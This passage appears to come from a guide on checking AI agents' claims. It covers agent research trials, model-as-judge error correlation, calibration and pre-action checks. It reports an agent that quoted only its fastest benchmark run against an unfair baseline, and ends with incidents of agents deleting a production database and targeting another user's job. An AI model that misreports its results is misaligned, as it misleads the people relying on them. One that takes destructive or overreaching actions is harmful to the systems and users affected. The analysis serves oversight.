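In the experiments by Epoch AI and Fulcrum, agents tried to raise a score. Much research has no score, and agents seem to fail differently there. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agent's results as they would a conference submission, and rejected both with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

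Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their experiments were weak. They started with reasonable hypotheses, tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets, and dropped them when the tests failed. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Another tried six statistics for detecting when data has changed, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal was available inside the model, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

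Some of the agents' own checks were good. One agent ran a rival method with the same training budget and found that this overturned its paper's main claim. In the other project, repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding, until the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. The agents were much worse at deciding what to do next. When AI reviewers criticised the experimental design, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.

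The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, so they may have been harsh. Two papers is also a very small sample. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software showed nearly all the same failures. The papers may have had no inflated results because the agents had no single number to inflate. A reader should check whether an agent reported only selected runs when it was trying to improve a score, and whether its tests were too weak when it reports that an idea failed.

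### Findings that held up

Some agents' findings have held up when checked. The 7.6% speed-up in Fulcrum's experiment was real and beat the best published time. Fable 5 began training on smaller images and switched to full-sized ones later, a technique that others had used elsewhere but not in the public record of this contest. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* reports that another AI system made a GPU program used in the protein-structure model AlphaFold over 15% faster than the best human versions. The expert engineers who set the task called the result "legit". In both cases, anyone with the right hardware could run the old and new programs side by side.

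Kosmos's study of cooled mice could also be checked because a human team had already analysed the same data. The team hadn't published its results, so Kosmos couldn't have copied them. Both analyses identified the same chemical pathway as the most altered. Nine of Kosmos's top fifteen chemicals matched the team's list, and the estimated changes were nearly identical. Every statement in a Kosmos report also links to the code or paper behind it. But Mitchener and colleagues chose which discoveries to present, so these successes don't show how often Kosmos is right.

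New physical experiments can provide even stronger evidence. Ding and colleagues describe a battery material that ChatBattery proposed and researchers then made in a laboratory. But a laboratory result also depends on the measurement. Researchers reported that A-Lab, an automated laboratory, had made dozens of new compounds, but critics later questioned whether it had identified them correctly.

In most research, the evidence for an agent's claim is a score the agent produced itself. Of the nine systems in the survey that used their results to choose the next experiment, only one based that choice on an outside measurement, and it predates language-model agents. Agents' mathematical results are easier to trust because a proof checker can verify them independently.

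### The third claim in the upgrade plan

An agent that planned a database upgrade wrote, "A trial on a copy ran 18% faster." The company will upgrade whatever the speed, but a manager now wants to cancel an order for a new server because of this figure, so checking it is worth an hour of an engineer's time.

The trace shows that the agent timed the same set of queries once on version 8, which took 100 seconds, and six times on version 9, which took 94, 91, 88, 93, 82 and 92 seconds. The agent reported the fastest version 9 run. The six runs averaged 90 seconds, which reduces the gain to 10%.

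The baseline was also unfair. The agent had loaded the data afresh into version 9, and a fresh load packs the records closely together, which would speed up either version. The version 8 database had gaps left by years of deleted orders. The real upgrade will convert the existing files and leave those gaps in place.

The engineer therefore compares the converted copy from the pilot with a version 8 copy of the same data, on the same machine. Each version runs ten times, with a restart before every run. As a control, the engineer compares version 8 with itself.

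| Comparison | Apparent gain |
|---|---|
| Best of six runs against one run of version 8 | 18% |
| Average of six runs against one run of version 8 | 10% |
| Ten runs of each version on matching copies | 2% |
| Version 8 against itself | 1% |

Individual runs vary by about 5%, so the uncertainty in the 2% speedup is 5 × √(2/10), or about 2.2 percentage points. Version 9 could plausibly be anywhere from 2% slower to 6% faster. The pilot copy also holds only 5% of the data, so the full database may behave differently. In the list of claims, the engineer replaces "18% faster" with "no clear difference in speed on a 5% copy", and the manager keeps the server order.

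## Using models to check other models' claims

For claims that code can't settle, teams often ask a second model to review the first one's work. On narrow questions, good models do this about as well as people. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on whether they could tell if an agent's output met a single stated requirement, in 2,458 cases. On a scale where guessing scores 50, the best model scored 94.7 on research reports and 89.4 on coding traces, compared with 94.5 and 90.5 for human annotators.

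Even an accurate reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the author. There are four main options, from least to most independent:

1. the same model in the same conversation
2. the same model in a new conversation
3. a different model
4. a model with tools that fetch new evidence

Asking a model to review work in the same conversation takes no preparation, but the model has to process the whole conversation again. In a new conversation, the model needs only the work under review. Using a different model may mean sending company data to a second provider, and giving the reviewing model tools adds time for searches and test runs.

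### Asking the same model again

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reported that models couldn't improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback. Accuracy could even fall, which happens when a model spoils more right answers than it corrects wrong ones. For example, if 90 of 100 answers are right and the model corrects three wrong answers but makes five right ones wrong, only 88 are right after the review.

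*Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification* (2024) later described a prompting method that helped models correct their own answers, though mostly on short problems whose answers were numbers or names. Many newer models also reason at length before answering, which gives them a chance to catch errors unprompted. The benefit seems to vary by task. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity’s First Exam* that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

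Self-checking also did badly in *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images and then judged answers in a new conversation. They accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Each model also judged the other models' wrong answers, without knowing which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a model that would accept a wrong answer from another model half the time would accept it from itself 70% to 90% of the time.

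Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, since the model repeated its error in 79% of cases. When Jin and colleagues let the models revise their answers over five rounds of self-checking, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Leading models reviewing text probably accept far fewer wrong answers than this. But the experiment shows that a new conversation doesn't make a model independent of its own mistakes.

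### A new conversation or a different model

Song (2026) compared the first three options directly in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), and Song had it plant five errors in each. Several reviewers then looked for faults. In the table, the reviewers in new conversations saw only the work, not the original request. The last column, F1, combines the other two into a single score.

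| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that match a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | 28% | 26% | 27.1 |
| Same model, second pass in that conversation | 23% | 21% | 21.7 |
| Same model, new conversation | 27% | 32% | 28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 28% | 32.1 |

Only the second pass differed from the new conversation by more than chance could easily explain. So a single review by a different model was not clearly better than one by the author's own model, and a small, cheap reviewer had no advantage.

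The different models found different errors. One review by Opus in a new conversation and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Opus found 64. The mixed pair also did better in the other runs, finding 45% to 57% of errors compared with 30% to 43% for the Opus pair. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

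The models' scores also varied with the type of work. Opus had the highest F1 on code, at 40.7 compared with 29.8 for GPT-5.4, but on tutorials it scored 24.5 and GPT-5.4 scored 40.7. Song didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance.

The exact figures are uncertain because the records of the same-model reviews don't include the models' raw output, and nobody checked by hand whether the software matched findings to errors correctly. Some unmatched findings may also be real faults that nobody planted. But the best pair missed 65 planted errors, so two models finding no errors is a poor reason to stop checking a critical claim.

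Different models also raise their own false alarms. About 9% of the unmatched findings from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer said that a real tool or feature didn't exist. A web search would settle many such cases, which is one reason to give the reviewer tools.

A reviewer with tools can learn something the author didn't know. According to the 2023 paper on self-correction, models checked their answers better with search engines and calculators, and wrote better code when they saw the results of running it. But the tool has to provide evidence that bears on the claim. For the upgrade plan, that means opening a version 8 file in version 9, not finding the vendor's page again. The reviewer also has to read the evidence correctly, as the false alarms from citation checkers with database access showed.

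### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of wrong claims. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they always miss the same claims, both miss 20%. For cases in between, let m be the share that each checker misses and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The share that both miss is then

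m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

If the two checkers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of wrong claims. The second checker then catches 8 of every 20 wrong claims that the first misses, compared with 16 if their errors were independent.

If 10% of claims are wrong and neither checker rejects correct ones, about 2.2% of the claims that pass one check are wrong. A second check would reduce this to 0.4% if the checkers' errors were independent, but only to 1.3% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. In Song's experiment, the correlation between Opus's and GPT-5.4's errors works out to about 0.3.

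Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some hoped to make programs safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea on 27 versions that students at two universities had written independently from one specification. Most versions were very reliable. But in a million tests, two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different programmers had made similar mistakes on the same difficult parts.

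The most capable models also share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

A standard formula converts this correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. For n judges, it is

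n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than their average individual accuracy of 92%.

Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem of shared errors. Leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Gemini models. The errors of leading models were almost unrelated to those of small open-weight ones (0.07), but a reviewer that makes different errors isn't much use if it makes too many. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the accuracy of its vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, and GPT, Claude and Grok each still did better on their own.

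Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If a reference answer is wrong, every judge that gets the question right appears to have made the same error. This would affect accurate judges most, because they make few errors of their own.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar problem in a larger panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their nine votes gave about as much information as two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost always. More elaborate ways of counting the votes barely helped, and the best single judge matched or beat the panel.

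The models in that panel are older, and the reference answers were the majority views of 100 people, who often disagreed. Kohli also identified the best judge after seeing the results, which someone choosing a judge in advance can't do. Still, the experiment gives little reason to run nine judges.

### Two measures of shared errors

Two other studies seem to disagree about how often models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding traces.

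The two figures measure different things. The 60% is how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It doesn't show how often they failed on the same question. Overlap usually means the share of cases misjudged by at least one model that were misjudged by both. The judges in the second study could answer only yes or no, so whenever two of them were wrong on the same case, they gave the same wrong answer.

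A low overlap also doesn't show that judges err independently. In the worked example, at least one of the two independent checkers misses 36% of wrong claims and both miss 4%, so their overlap is 4/36, or 11%. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 12/28, or 43%. The overlap expected by chance is smaller for more accurate judges. If two judges each err in 8% of cases, roughly the rate for the leading judges on research reports, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 4%. An overlap of 16% therefore means the judges made many different errors, but still erred together more often than independent judges would.

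### Being right once and being right every time

A model can answer a question correctly once and fail when asked again. *Humanity's First Exam* measures this with 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped into families of four closely related questions. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Kelly and colleagues chose the original questions because at least one model had got them wrong, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

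The lower score is a better guide for someone using a model to check a long run of claims, because the single-try score describes only one verdict. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so it makes sense to check numbers that an agent read from a chart or screenshot against the underlying data.

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random errors. In tests by Peng and colleagues, most of the gain came within three to five votes, because further votes can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. If the verdicts differ, at least one must be wrong, which suggests the claim needs a better check, but even when they all agree, the judge may be repeating the same mistake.

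More consistent models can also make more mistakes. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce answers and then judge whether those answers met the original instructions. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the medical errors that physicians had identified. This result may not hold beyond these ten models and one medical data set, but it is a good reason not to choose a checker for its consistency alone.

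### Biases of model judges

Judges with similar overall scores can differ in strictness. On coding traces, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 became more lenient, and Opus was the stricter of the two. Telling a judge to be strict had unpredictable effects. On coding traces, it raised the score of Qwen3.5-27B, a weaker model, by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's score by 9.2.

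A judge also tends to overrate work containing errors it would make itself. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own company, and lowered the scores of models better than the judge. Judges that compare two answers may also favour one because of the order they appear in, so it is best to randomise that order.

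Before relying on a model as a judge, a team should test it on a sample of the team's own claims that are already known to be true or false. The sample should include false claims because a judge that accepts everything would get a perfect score on true claims alone.

### How to set up a review

The reviewer should usually not see the author's reasoning. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions that included a misleading hint, such as "The majority of respondents chose Option B." The model Qwen2.5-72B answered first and was right 83% of the time. Other models then answered either alone or after reading Qwen's reasoning and answer:

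| Reviewer | Right when working alone | Right after reading Qwen's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 88.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 86.5% | 72.5% |
| GLM-5 | 72.5% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 40.0% |

Four of the five did worse after reading the reasoning, and Kimi, the best when working alone, became the worst reviewer. These four also scored lower than Qwen, so they must have overturned many of its right answers, unless the experiment misread their replies. When the hint claimed that experts preferred an option, three reviewers improved and two did worse. Each figure rests on about 200 questions, so the evidence supports hiding the reasoning by default but doesn't show that this always helps. Passing the reasoning along also roughly doubles the response time, because the second model has to wait for the first.

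The reviewer still needs the requirement and the evidence. Without the rule "Orders over $50 ship free", no reviewer could know that the shop's new code was wrong. A reviewer checking a claim about what the agent did needs the tool calls and their results, as FaithDetector does, but not the agent's explanation of them.

It also seems better to ask a reviewer for faults than for approval. "Which statement in the documentation would make this step fail?" gives the reviewer something to look for, while "Is this plan sound?" invites a general impression. None of these studies compared the two wordings directly, but Jin and colleagues found that a specific question helped. In their method, MirageCheck, the model solves the problem again without seeing its first answer. The model then identifies a visible detail that would distinguish the two answers and records that detail in a new conversation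 with both answers hidden. Finally, it decides which answer the observation supports.

MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best alternative method. But the published averages imply that it also rejected about 38% of right answers, up from about 26%, so part of the improvement came from rejecting more answers, whether right or wrong. Asking a reviewer to list problems has a similar drawback, because it will often list some that aren't real.

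As with citations, requiring a word-for-word quotation with each finding makes the finding quicker to check and false alarms easier to dismiss. The reviewer should also have to provide a quotation when it approves a claim, because judges in the study by Peng and colleagues sometimes accepted evidence for part of a requirement as if it covered the whole. In a smaller test of MirageCheck, leaving out the recorded observation raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 53% to 69%.

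Each request should also cover only one claim if the evidence is long. When Peng and colleagues asked about four or five requirements at once, every judge they tested did worse on coding traces, often by more than ten points. On research reports, which were much shorter, combining the questions made little difference.

If two models reviewing a claim disagree, checking directly is better than asking a third model, which may share an error with one of the others. The disagreement often shows what to check. For example, if one model expects version 8 to read the converted files and the other doesn't, an engineer can open a converted file in version 8.

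### The record-keeping rules in the upgrade plan

To check whether the company's record-keeping rules allow it to delete the old volume, the engineer gives the rules, but not the agent's plan, to two models from different developers. The engineer asks each model to quote any passage that could forbid deleting the version 8 files once the orders are in version 9.

The first model finds nothing. The second quotes a sentence that requires the company to keep order records "in their original form" for seven years, and a search confirms that the sentence is in the rules. Instead of asking a third model, which might also have found nothing, the engineer sends the passage to the company's lawyer. The lawyer decides that the converted records don't count as the original form, so the company must archive a copy of the version 8 files before it deletes the volume.

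If both models had found nothing, the engineer would still have had to check that both had received the complete rules, because even very different models will miss the same passage if it is left out of the document they are given.

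## Stating uncertainty and judging stated confidence

Some claims stay uncertain after every check worth making, and forecasts always do. Someone about to act on such a claim needs to know how likely it is to be true and what that estimate rests on. "I am 95% sure" answers only half of this. A useful statement of uncertainty contains:

- the exact claim, worded so that someone can later tell whether it was true
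- a probability, or a range with a probability attached
- the evidence behind it
- what nobody has checked
- what would change the estimate

### How likely a claim is and how good the evidence is

Readers can't tell from a probability alone whether more checking would help. Someone might give a 50% chance of heads to both a new coin from a bank and a bent coin from a stranger. Long experience with ordinary coins supports the first estimate, so ten more tosses would hardly change it. Ten tosses of the bent coin could change the second estimate a lot, because the person chose 50% only for lack of information.

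Intelligence analysts and climate scientists both have rules for stating likelihood separately from the strength of the evidence. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that oversees American intelligence agencies (ODNI), requires analysts to state how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University reports that assessments that combined the two confused senior readers. Analysts should also state what causes the uncertainty and which new facts would change it.

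The climate rules come from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), written for the United Nations' climate panel. Report authors rate how strong the evidence is and how well it agrees, then combine the two into a level of confidence from "very low" to "very high". This level isn't a probability. They should give the probability of an event only when their confidence is high or very high, and they may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. The last rule would exclude the bent coin. For a decision that can't wait, though, a rough probability based on weak evidence is better than none, as long as the writer says in a separate sentence that the evidence is weak.

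Both bodies define their words for likelihood, but the definitions differ:

| Term | ODNI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |

An agent that writes "likely" could mean anything from 55% to near certainty. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range when there is enough information for one, partly because readers may interpret words like "likely" differently when the consequences seem serious. If words are necessary, it helps to decide on the number first. In CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, the analysts' task is to decide how likely an attack is, then find language that conveys exactly that judgement.

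### Rewriting a vague claim and a falsely precise one

The following two claims are invented.

| | Vague | Falsely precise |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "The fix should stop most of the crashes." | "3.28% of customer records will fail to import." |
| Exact claim | The fix stops at least 80% of the login crashes that users reported in October | The share of all customer records that will fail to import |
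| Probability or range | About 85% | 1% to 11%, with 95% probability |
| Evidence | It stopped 46 of 50 crashes, picked at random and replayed on a new phone | 2 of 61 records, picked at random, failed |
| Not checked | Older phones | Whether the imported records are correct |
| What would change it | The same crash on an older phone | A test on 1,000 records |

If every user had a new phone, the evidence for the fix would justify a probability above 95%. The stated probability is 85% because some phones weren't tested. The other claim correctly calculates 2 out of 61 as 3.28%, but one more failure would have made it 4.92%, so the decimals are meaningless as an estimate for the full set of records.

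### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts are calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities predict. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. The Brier score measures the accuracy of a set of forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

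Suppose an agent succeeds at 22% of its tasks but always forecasts 77%. Each success adds (0.77 − 1)² = 0.053 and each failure adds 0.77² = 0.593. The score is

0.22 × 0.053 + 0.78 × 0.593 = 0.47

If the agent always said 22%, it would score 0.22 × 0.608 + 0.78 × 0.048 = 0.17. More generally, if events happen with probability p and the forecast is always f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when f equals p. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by stating its real belief.

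Constant forecasts like these can be calibrated without separating successes from failures. Researchers measure that separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

### How well agents judge their own work

The 77% and 22% come from Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They had three models attempt 100 difficult coding tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance that the work was correct. It did this either before the work, using the task description and existing code, or afterwards, using the finished patch. In a third version, it also made the estimate afterwards but was told to look for bugs first.

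| Estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex (solved 35%) | Gemini 3 Pro (solved 22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (solved 27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (AUROC 0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average forecast was far too high. Gemini's forecasts after the work had a Brier score of 0.65, even worse than the 0.47 in the example, because most of them were close to 100% and the squared error was nearly 1 each time one of those was wrong.

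All three models' estimates separated successes from failures slightly better when made before the work than after it, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the assessor from how hard the task is. In one case, a small, tidy patch failed after an agent reviewing it had given it an 85% chance of being correct. An agent looking for bugs had given it 25%, after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the new field.

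Looking for bugs gave the best calibration with every model and cost a little over twice as much as an ordinary review. With GPT, however, it lowered the estimates for good and bad patches by about the same amount, and subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have much the same effect at no extra cost.

Agents did much better in *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), where five open-weight models answered hard research questions and stated their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, it was no better than 0.60, because agents often abandoned the line of search they had been confident or doubtful about. Rejecting every answer with a final confidence below 90% would have caught 76% of the wrong answers, and 88% of the rejected answers would have been wrong. Final confidence was still too high to read as a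 probability, since it averaged 65% and roughly a third of the runs succeeded.

The type of task probably doesn't explain the gap between the two studies. When Li and colleagues gave three of the models coding tasks on a command line, final confidence scored between 0.79 and 0.87. Those agents had run commands and seen the results, while the assessors in the other study could read the code but not run it. An agent's confidence may be more reliable when the agent has tested its work.

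Newer models aren't reliably better at stating their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Two had better Brier scores than the human tester, but the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and some newer models did worse than older ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of one narrow task, stated confidence carried no useful information about correctness for five of six leading models. It mainly reflected which model had answered. By contrast, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' confidence can help rank their actions but needs correcting before anyone treats it as a probability.

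### Search tools and overconfidence

Looking something up can make a model surer of a wrong answer. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared a small model's confidence on questions that it got wrong with and without tools:

| Questions | No tools | With the tool | After training to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, with search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
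| Mathematics, with code execution | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search raised the model's score on the general-knowledge questions from 16% to 34%, and to 43% after training, but the model's confidence also rose on the questions it still got wrong. Xuan and colleagues point out that a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question, while faulty code often produces an error message. This comparison used a model with only 3 billion parameters, so the effect may be smaller in leading models. The result is still a reason not to accept "I looked it up" as support for a high probability without reading the source.

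### Training agents to state better probabilities

Developers can also use the outcomes of an agent's attempts to train it to state its confidence accurately. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model played ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. At each step, the model stated its chance of eventually succeeding, and its reward depended partly on the Brier score of these forecasts. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate among forecasts of similar confidence, fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12.

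Much of that gain came from the model learning that success was rare. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. It also got somewhat better at telling success from failure, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the reward. The model had learned to predict which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail, although it showed some of that ability early on in a second game. A single run with a 14-billion-parameter model gave a smaller gain. These results don't show that the method works as well on large models doing office work.

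Training for calibration can reduce accuracy, depending on the reward. When Xuan and colleagues trained their small search agent with a common reward, it became well calibrated, but its accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 43% to 22%. Under that reward, a wrong answer given with no confidence could score as high as a right one. A version that always scored right answers higher preserved accuracy and still reduced the calibration error from 0.53 to 0.30.

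### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of being right therefore averages 0.05 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know", so it scores best by always guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) makes this argument and reports that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know". If developers choose and train models by such scores, they favour models that guess. Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better on average than "I don't know" when the search fails.

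Their remedy is to state a threshold t in the instructions and make wrong answers cost t/(1 − t) points. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, for t = 0.75 it is 3 (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3), and for t = 0.9 it is 9. With a penalty of 9, an answer that is 95% likely to be right is worth 0.5 points on average, and one that is 80% likely loses a full point.

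A user can put such a rule in an agent's instructions, but it works only if the agent's estimate of p is good. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested something close to t = 0.5 by offering models a series of nine coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The jobs were chosen so that each model could do about half of them. The models' decisions were sensible given their own estimates, but every model's estimates were too high, even after it had seen its earlier failures. Some, including the Claude Sonnet models, earned more with experience, mostly by declining more jobs. These models are now old, but the experiment shows that a penalty for wrong answers can't make up for poor estimates.

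### Recalibrating from a log of past claims

Anyone who uses an agent regularly can correct its probabilities with a log. Each entry needs the claim, the agent's stated confidence and whether the claim proved true, according to something other than the agent. Suppose a log of 200 claims looks like this:

| Stated confidence | Claims | Proved true | Probability to use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 120 | 84 | 70% |
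| 80% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 60% | 30 | 15 | 50% |

When the agent next says 95%, the user reads it as 70%. On the claims in the log, this lowers the Brier score from 0.27 to 0.22, and the gain on new claims would probably be a little smaller. The last row is based on only 30 claims, so the true figure could be between about 33% and 67%. With short logs, it is better to fit one smooth curve to all the claims, a method called Platt scaling. Kaddour and colleagues applied it to the estimates GPT made after doing the work and reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01.

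After that correction, GPT's estimates separated good patches from bad ones just as poorly as before. Recalibration changes the numbers but keeps their order, so it can't add information missing from the agent's original estimates. If successes and failures receive the same forecasts, the best correction based on a log is to replace every forecast with the average success rate.

The log should also include a random sample of claims, so that it represents the kind of claims it will be used to correct. If people record only the claims that looked doubtful, the corrected probabilities will be too low. Each model needs its own log, with a separate one for each kind of claim, because an agent that is usually right about test results may be poor at predicting how long a job will take. A new version of the model needs new entries.

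### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a log of past errors into a range with a guaranteed success rate. Suppose a company has recorded an agent's forecast and the actual duration for each of 19 maintenance jobs. An engineer divides the actual duration by the forecast for each job, and the largest ratio is 4. If the next job is the same sort of job as the other 19, its ratio is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. It therefore has at most a 5% chance of being the largest, so there is at least a 95% chance that the job will take no more than four times its forecast.

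With n past jobs and an allowed error rate of α, the limit is the kth smallest ratio, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 19 jobs, for example, the 90% limit is the 18th smallest ratio. The method can't give a 95% limit with fewer than 19 jobs.

The guarantee holds however bad the agent's forecasts are, although bad forecasts produce wide ranges. It requires the new case and the past ones to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change the probabilities. A new model or an unusual job breaks that assumption. The 95% is also an average over all jobs. The limit might hold for 99% of routine jobs but only 70% of large ones, so a user who applies it only to large jobs would be wrong 30% of the time instead of 5%.

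### The fourth claim in the upgrade plan

The agent that planned the database upgrade wrote, "I am 95% sure downtime stays under ten minutes." The company's logs happen to match the two examples above. Correcting for the first log lowers the agent's confidence from 95% to 70%, and correcting for the second raises the upper limit on downtime from ten minutes to 40.

Neither correction is enough, because none of the past jobs involved converting a whole database, and the agent's estimate left the conversion out. The pilot provides better evidence. Converting 5% of the data took six minutes, and the engineer now converts 10%, which takes 13. If the time grows in proportion to the data, the full conversion will take 130 minutes. But doubling the data slightly more than doubled the time, and if that pattern continues, the full conversion will take about 170 minutes. Stopping, restarting and checking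 the shop's software adds about ten minutes.

The engineer replaces the agent's sentence in the list of claims:

*The shop will be offline for between two and three and a half hours (about 80% likely). The evidence is limited: two conversions, of 5% and 10% of the data, took 6 and 13 minutes on a test machine. Nobody has converted the full database or timed a conversion on the live server. A trial on a full copy would replace most of this estimate with a measurement.*

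The 80% is the engineer's judgement, because two runs are too few to calculate a frequency or a conformal limit. The chance of staying under ten minutes is close to zero, so the company moves the upgrade from the planned weekday lunch break to a Sunday night.

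## Checking an action just before it takes effect

An agent can follow a correct plan and still do damage with the final command, because conditions can change after the plan is checked and because the plan is less exact than the command.

The system may have changed in the meantime. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, describe a case at DataTalks.Club in February 2026. A coding agent ran a command to remove infrastructure, using an out-of-date record of that infrastructure, and deleted the production (live) database along with its automatic snapshots. The data was recovered a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support team held internally.

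An action's target may also be ambiguous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else.

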